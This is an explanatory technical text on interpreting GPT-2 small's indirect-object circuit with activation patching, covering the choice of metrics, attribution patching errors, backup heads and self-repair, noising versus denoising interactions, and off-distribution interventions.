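Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using random single-token names. Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and it was higher in 99.3 percent of examples. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49 percent. For the second prompt in path patching, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names.

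They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as involved in the task and sorted them into seven groups. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John".

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
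| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", read from the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", read from the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, read from "Mary" and raise her logit |
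| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Read from names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the logits, first patching the direct path from each head to the output. Patching this path sharply reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and increased it for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

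The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's output-value matrix and the unembedding matrix. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the two negative heads, the name was in the top five 98 percent of the time when the sign of the matrix was reversed. The researchers speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when those predictions are wrong.

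The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching paths into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Changing what all four send to the name movers shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads might be sending the name to avoid, its position, or both. To test this, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with those from prompts that differed in only the names or only their positions. When the other prompt had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same names but with the first two in the opposite order, the difference fell to −0.99, and the model favoured the wrong name. Both signals matter, but position matters more. Reversing the first two names doesn't change the right answer, but it does change which position the name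 movers should avoid, so the replaced output directed them away from the position of the right answer.

The S-inhibition heads read from the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that write there and affect the S-inhibition heads' values. They found two that read from the first "John" (0.1 and 3.0) and two that read from the token after it (5.5 and 6.9). The second pair behave like induction heads, which read from the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and rely on a previous-token head to mark it. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys led to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys led to the remaining three early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which have less distinct attention patterns.

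Wang and colleagues checked these roles outside the task by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers to make sure they hadn't missed any, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had started to copy the name. They repeated the path patching without the name movers and kept the eight strongest heads that weren't already in another group. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The researchers suspect the model learned this redundancy because its training used dropout, which randomly disables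 parts of a network.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They kept the original output of each of the circuit's 26 heads only at the position where it acts in the circuit, about 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. The average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of it.

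This test left all the MLPs in place. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. So the 26 heads aren't enough by themselves, and the study doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

Smaller circuits can also recover more than 87 percent of the logit difference. A version without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three fuzzy heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Removing just the two negative heads from the 26 raised the logit difference to 4.07, well above the full model's. A researcher can therefore improve the recovery figure by leaving out heads that the model uses.

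In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike, and they did when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole group. However, when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain why removing them had this effect.

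Under this account, the model relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the right name as well should confuse it. This prediction was correct. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

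The result dates from 2022 and concerns a 2019 model, but researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study when GPT-2 small fails, and reports 79.7 percent accuracy. This is lower than the 99.3 percent figure, probably because the standard is stricter, such as requiring the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI system that can recite the circuit from its training data may appear to have discovered it, which makes the task a poor test of automated research.

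### Swapped names or random noise

A researcher can create a corrupted run without a second prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in a 2022 study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, which had seemed to show where the model recalls facts. With swapped tokens, this peak almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped tokens. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapped tokens gave sharper results.

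Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the second "John" in prompts to GPT-2 small, where they could compare the results with Wang and colleagues' circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the other name replaced the second "John", the right answer changed and the heads' attention followed it, so they were still working normally. When noise was added instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

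Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although the head helps on clean prompts, where it detects the repeated name. The head reads almost directly from the noisy embeddings, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise probably disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and recommend swapping tokens instead wherever the prompt allows. I consider their evidence strong for this task because the attention patterns show the disruption directly.

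The choice of which token to corrupt also affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mentions of the two names instead, almost every combination of method and metric found all three.

### Choosing a metric

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference instead of the probability of the right answer, because measuring probability can miss components that work against that answer. After they swapped the second name, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03. A patch could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, but a head needed an effect of about −0.027 to stand out. Negative head 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they used three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005, and they missed both negative heads. They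 found the missed heads in both cases with the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

As with direct logit attribution, the same change in a logit also changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. Accuracy is even less useful for exploring a model. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the correct answer's lead, measuring accuracy may assign the whole effect to whichever head changes the answer from wrong to right.

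KL divergence compares the full distributions over next tokens. The effect of a patch is the amount by which it brings the output closer to the clean distribution:

effect = D_KL(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D_KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

This metric penalises any departure from the clean output, so a circuit can't score better by leaving out the negative heads. But it also counts changes that have nothing to do with Mary and John. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the run is done, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

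### Attribution patching

Each patch needs its own forward pass, which becomes impractical for small components in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the metric M changes with each activation a. For noising, the estimate is

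effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken in the clean run. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same idea to connections between components and keeps the highest-scoring ones as a circuit.

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from the clean value to the corrupted one, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and its score for "Mary" is 6 higher than its score for "John". The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998. A corrupted query changes the gap from +6 to −2, which lowers the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at +6, where the weight changes by only about 0.0025 per unit, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

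Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching missed in this way. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

A second kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are +5 and −4.5, the true total is 0.5, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the right value. To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

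KL divergence doesn't work with the noising estimate. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and so is the estimate for every component.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors by comparing estimated and true effects for the five most important components. The average error, as a share of the full range of true effects, was 7 percent for a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B, 18 percent for the task with two names in GPT-2 small, and 69 percent for factual recall in Pythia-410M.

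In GPT-2 small, the estimated effect of head 4.11 was less than a quarter of its true effect. The head ranked seventh by actual patching but 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, though Wang and colleagues had classified it as a previous-token head.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. The leading term of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Adding this term reduced the GPT-2 error from 18 to 12 percent, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3 percent. The correction can also overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, and five steps brought it down only to 18 percent.

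Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, corrections learned on some factual prompts cut the error in estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75 to 79 percent on new factual prompts.

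Kramár and colleagues rank components with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch, and then check the highest-ranked ones with real patches. These checks take one run per component and catch those that the estimate overrates. An important component could still be ranked too low to be checked, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

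## When one component's effect depends on another

Noising a component and denoising it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. The simplest case has two components, A and B, and an output that is either 0 or 1. Both components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast an OR connection, where either component alone is enough to produce a 1, with an AND connection, where the output is 1 only if both are on.

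| Run | A | B | Output with OR | Output with AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | on | on | 1 | 1 |
| A noised | off | on | 1 | 0 |
| A denoised | on | off | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | off | off | 0 | 0 |

Noising A leaves the output at its clean value of 1 with OR and lowers it to 0 with AND. Denoising A raises the output from its corrupted value of 0 to 1 with OR and leaves it at 0 with AND. The same is true of B. A researcher who only noises would therefore miss both components of an OR connection, and one who only denoises would miss both components of an AND connection.

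### The interaction effect

The gap between the two measurements is the interaction effect:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect
= (clean − noised) − (denoised − corrupted)
= clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

For OR this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for AND it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative interaction means the component has less effect when the rest of the model is in its clean state, often because something else can do the same job. A positive interaction means the component has its full effect only when the rest of the model is in its clean state.

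In a language model, everything outside the patched component plays the role of B, and the interaction can take any value. Suppose Mary's lead over John is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. If noising a head lowers the lead to 2.5 and denoising it raises the lead to 1, the effects are 0.5 and 2, so the interaction is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

### Compensation after a removal

Backup heads are the best-known case of redundancy in a language model. In GPT-2 small, they copy the recipient's name mainly when the name movers are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

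In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. This eliminates the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

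In one example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the same token's logit by much more than before. Later MLPs, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The removed layer's direct effect best predicted how later layers responded at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of compensation, although it may contribute to it in GPT-2.

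McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways an early component can have a total effect of zero. In erasure, a later component cancels whatever the early one writes. In self-repair, the later component writes nothing while the early one is present, but supplies the same output when the early one is removed. Removing the early component changes nothing in either case, but the two components' combined output supports the answer only in self-repair.

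Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time from several models running on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

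### How much of it is normalisation

Some self-repair needs no other head or MLP, because removing a head usually lowers the final σ, which enlarges everything that remains. If σ′ is the value after the removal, Rushing and Nanda's formula is

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

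Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share at 0 and 100 percent to keep out extreme values. The type of ablation also matters. Setting the output of one Pythia-160M head to zero shrank σ on all of the tokens to which the head contributed most, while replacing it with the head's output on other text shrank σ on 91 percent of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding σ fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

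In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This may be partly because they measured the gap between "true" and "false" answers, and a logit difference is less sensitive to σ than a single logit.

The remaining compensation comes from later heads and MLPs, sometimes from very few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons offset a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases.

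### Dormant backups or constant opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair after a component is removed is already present in the intact model. On their account, a later component constantly counteracts an earlier one, and stops doing so when the earlier one is removed. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that a component starts working when another goes missing.

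They tested this by weakening a signal in steps instead of deleting it. As four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, they scaled the signal in one or two key neurons of each model from its normal strength (+1) through zero to its opposite (−1). They measured how much 81 later neurons and similar directions contributed to the answer. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them in opposition to the signal, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough to trigger it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two others with a median error of 9 percent of the full range.

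Some of this opposition is visible without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. When they scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

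Both mechanisms can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. It reports that the backup heads' response grew with each removal, while the heads that suppress copying lost almost all of their effect.

The distinction matters for patching because a component that cancels a fixed proportion of another's output causes no interaction. Suppose a head adds 3 to Mary's lead and a later neuron cancels 70 percent of whatever the head adds. Noising the head lowers the lead by 0.9 and denoising it raises the lead by 0.9, so the interaction is zero, although both effects are far below the direct score of 3. Suppose instead that the neuron is a backup that supplies the 3 only when the head is missing and the prompt still contains the right information. Noising the head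 then has no effect, denoising it raises the lead by 3, and the interaction is −3. Comparing direct and total effects reveals both kinds of compensation, but only the second causes a gap between noising and denoising.

### Redistribution inside the attention softmax

Redundancy can also occur within a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and whose values, reduced to single numbers, are 1, 1 and 0. The head therefore outputs 1. Removing the first position's score makes the softmax move its weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

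Gradients miss the two scores as well, and so does attribution patching, which relies on gradients. If o is the head's output, the gradient of o with respect to the score of position j is

a_j (v_j − o)

where a_j is the attention weight and v_j the value. In the example, v_1 and o are both 1, so the gradient is zero. With less extreme scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the first position's gradient is still only 0.0017.

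GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the forward pass unchanged and corrects the gradients. For the backward pass through the softmax, it uses a temperature of 2, computing the attention weights as if every score were half as large. In the example, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula gives 0.019, about eleven times the original value. GIM also holds σ fixed in the normalisations and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as an attention weight and a value.

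To test the method, Edin and colleagues ranked the input tokens by importance, removed them starting with the most important, and recorded the average share of the output that was lost. For Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset, this share was 0.62 with GIM, 0.60 with the best competing method and 0.39 with an ordinary gradient method. GIM scored best in most combinations of seven models and six datasets. However, the temperature change sometimes made the rankings worse in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and the researchers acknowledge that it may help the other models for reasons unrelated to redistribution.

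Edin and colleagues defend giving full credit to redundant components with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, both are responsible. Edin and colleagues would give no credit to a backup that acts only after another component is removed, since it contributed nothing to the original answer. Gong and colleagues want such backups in the circuit, because without them it can't account for what the model does when its main components fail. Leaving these backups out suits explaining the run that took place, while including them suits predicting what an intervention would do.

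### How far noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much interactions distort the results of ordinary patching. They start from the definition above, rearranged:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

They computed all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each clean prompt was a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and its corrupted partner had three unrelated names. For name mover 9.9 (L9H9 in their notation), the denoising effect was 2.575 and the interaction was −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. Restoring this head has a large effect when nothing else in the model favours "Mary", but removing it has little effect when everything else is intact.

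The agreement between the two rankings across all heads depends heavily on the task and the corrupted prompt. In the "later year" task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
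| Two names | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this pattern with an upper limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K

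Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, δ_B is the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the two runs. δ_M and δ_B are small when the prompts are similar. If the later layers are linear, K and the interaction are both zero.

Tracr, a popular tool for testing interpretability methods, compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between components in 99 of 129 Tracr models, so a method that succeeds on these models may still fail on a trained one.

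### Which heads each ranking misses

The table gives the effects for seven heads in the circuit, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
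| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underestimates the importance of heads that copy the name. Head 9.6 even appears harmful, because the logit difference rises when the researchers remove it. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

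Denoising underestimates the importance of the circuit's nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads). All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. Restoring one of them in a run with three different names has almost no effect, because the other heads that detect and use the repetition still lack the information they need.

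Using more similar prompts would make the rankings agree but wouldn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, a name still occurs twice, and noising also leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The effects also vary a lot across prompts, which can't be seen from the averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

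### Removing groups of heads

Components can also interact with one another when a researcher noises several at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Its sign is the reverse of the earlier one. Noising either of two OR components alone has an effect of 0, and noising both has an effect of 1, so their cross-interaction is +1. With two AND components, noising either one or both has an effect of 1, so their cross-interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

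Two MLPs in GPT-2 small are partly redundant in this sense. In the task with the years, removing the second MLP lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and removing the third lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The most striking result concerns the whole model. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered Mary's lead by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by more, 4.75, and the order was the same for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the lead by 1.44. Apart from rounding, the numbers fit together as

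4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.68

where −2.52 is the cross-interaction between the two groups. The outside heads therefore help the right answer by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but reduce its lead by 1.08 once the circuit is gone. Calling them helpful or harmful makes sense only together with the state of the circuit.

The same measurements show how other heads' noising effects change when the three name movers are missing. The effect of backup head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of backup head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 changed far more than any backup head's, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation in this circuit therefore seems to come from reduced opposition to the right name, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts.

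### What patching one site at a time cannot distinguish

Circuit explanations often reuse a head's measured effect to predict what would happen after a change elsewhere. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* whether patching one component, or site, at a time can justify such predictions.

Take two heads, A and B, where B reads A's output, and summarise their outputs as single numbers a and b. Both are 0 in the clean run, and whenever B recomputes, it copies A, so b = a. Patching A alone can reach only states where b = a. Patching B alone can reach only states where a = 0. Now compare two possible rules for the logit difference:

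Rule 1: a + b
Rule 2: a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term in rule 2 is zero if a = 0 or b = a, so the rules agree on every result that patching one head at a time can produce. If the researcher sets a to 1 and b to 2 in the same run, rule 1 gives 3 and rule 2 gives 4.

Kadu and colleagues counted how much of a rule can go undetected in this way. A cubic rule for two sites has ten adjustable numbers, or dimensions, one for each of the terms 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Patching A reaches states along one line, and patching B reaches states along another. Along each line, the rule becomes a cubic in one variable, which four numbers determine. Two lines would give eight numbers, but the lines cross at the clean state, where the two cubics must agree, so the experiments fix only seven. They can't detect the other three dimensions, or 30 percent. With five sites, a cubic rule has 56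 dimensions and the experiments fix 1 + 5 × 3 = 16, leaving 71.4 percent undetected.

These counts assume that B's output is a linear function of A's. If a normalisation connects the two sites, single-site patching can completely miss only terms of degree five or higher, and in the softmax case that Kadu and colleagues analysed, it can't completely miss any term. In their 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, it never completely missed a cubic rule. However, they could predict from each connection which interaction would be hard to detect this way, and in 171 runs its mean-square signal was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together. Single-site patching of trained models therefore gives some evidence about such interactions, but it is weak.

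None of this shows that trained models contain large interactions of this kind. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection directly, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in GPT-2 small, and found that the effects were close to additive. They replaced the outputs of one head from each group, separately and together, and applied the four-run formula:

change in B's effect = both replaced − only A replaced − only B replaced + neither replaced

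When replacing only the S-inhibition head's output, the researchers held the name mover's output at its clean value. For each pair of heads and each prompt, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62 percent of its typical size (root mean square). An earlier measurement of the name mover's effect would therefore usually remain almost exact after such a change.

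The researchers then set two limits on the size of the change and registered them before collecting new data. All eight sentence templates stayed within both limits on 24 new prompts. Single combinations could deviate more, and the median worst-case deviation in the original runs was 17.4 percent.

Kadu and colleagues nevertheless call the result exploratory. Their registered plan also required a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, and most of those interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise. It is therefore still unclear whether heads in the circuit interact more than other heads do, but this gives no reason to doubt the small values for the tested connection.

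The finding is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9, because that figure compares runs in which the entire rest of the model changes, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head. S-inhibition heads influence the name mover mainly by changing where it attends, and Kadu and colleagues also excluded that route by forcing the name mover's output.

### When joint patching is worth its cost

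Patching every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs per prompt, and larger groups quickly become impossible to test exhaustively. The precaution that takes the least compute is to denoise each head as well as noise it, which only doubles the number of single-head runs. If the two effects agree, and the goal is to find the main components for one kind of prompt, there is little reason to test combinations of heads.

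Rushing and Nanda argue that ablations still find the important components, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. This is a reasonable general expectation, but name mover 9.6 is a clear exception, ranking 142nd out of 144 heads by noising. Agreement between noising and denoising also doesn't guarantee that a component's effect is independent of other components. The two effects differ by only 0.07 for backup head 10.2, yet its noising effect grows about sixfold when the name movers are removed.

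Joint patching is therefore worth the extra runs when a researcher wants to claim that a component is unimportant or that a circuit is complete. For these claims, Gong and colleagues offer a compromise between single patches and an exhaustive search. The researcher removes a known group, such as the three name movers, and measures how much this increases the effect of removing each other head. With 141 other heads, this takes 284 runs per prompt.

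Their score ranked a true backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method depends on removing the right group. The score also measures changes in the whole output distribution, so it can pick out backup heads whose effect on the logit difference hardly changes.

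Predicting what happens when two particular heads change together calls for Kadu and colleagues' four-run test, which needs two extra runs for each combination. Fitting a model to single-site results is a poor substitute. When they used a cubic model fitted this way to predict the interactions, the median error was 7.45 logits, while assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

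## Whether an intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

Suppose a researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and "Mary" overtakes "John" again. This is a fact about the patched model. To conclude that the unpatched model uses this activation to choose "Mary", the researcher needs three more premises:

1. The patched state is one that the model could reach on ordinary text.
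2. The effect runs through the pathway that the researcher names.
3. No other explanation fits the results equally well.

All three are easiest to get wrong when a patch replaces only one direction within an activation instead of a whole head or layer. Researchers use such patches because one activation often carries several pieces of information. They usually find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching along it produces the answers a hypothesis predicts. The share of patches that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

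### States that ordinary text doesn't produce

Each part of a patched state comes from a real run, but the combination may never occur in one. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. For almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates, some patch of this kind leaves the natural region. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods, including DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model, all produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

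Divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Such vectors make up the null space of W. Divergence is harmful when it activates something that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues show this with a network that reads four numbers (a, b, c, d), computes three neurons and chooses class A if their sum is positive:

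n₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
n₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
n₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

Each class has two natural inputs. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B inputs.

| Input | Vector | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
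| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch switches both inputs to class A, as intended, but for the first input the whole effect comes from n₃, which is zero for every natural input. Moving the patched vector to the nearest mixture of the two class-A vectors turns n₃ off, and that input is no longer classified as A.

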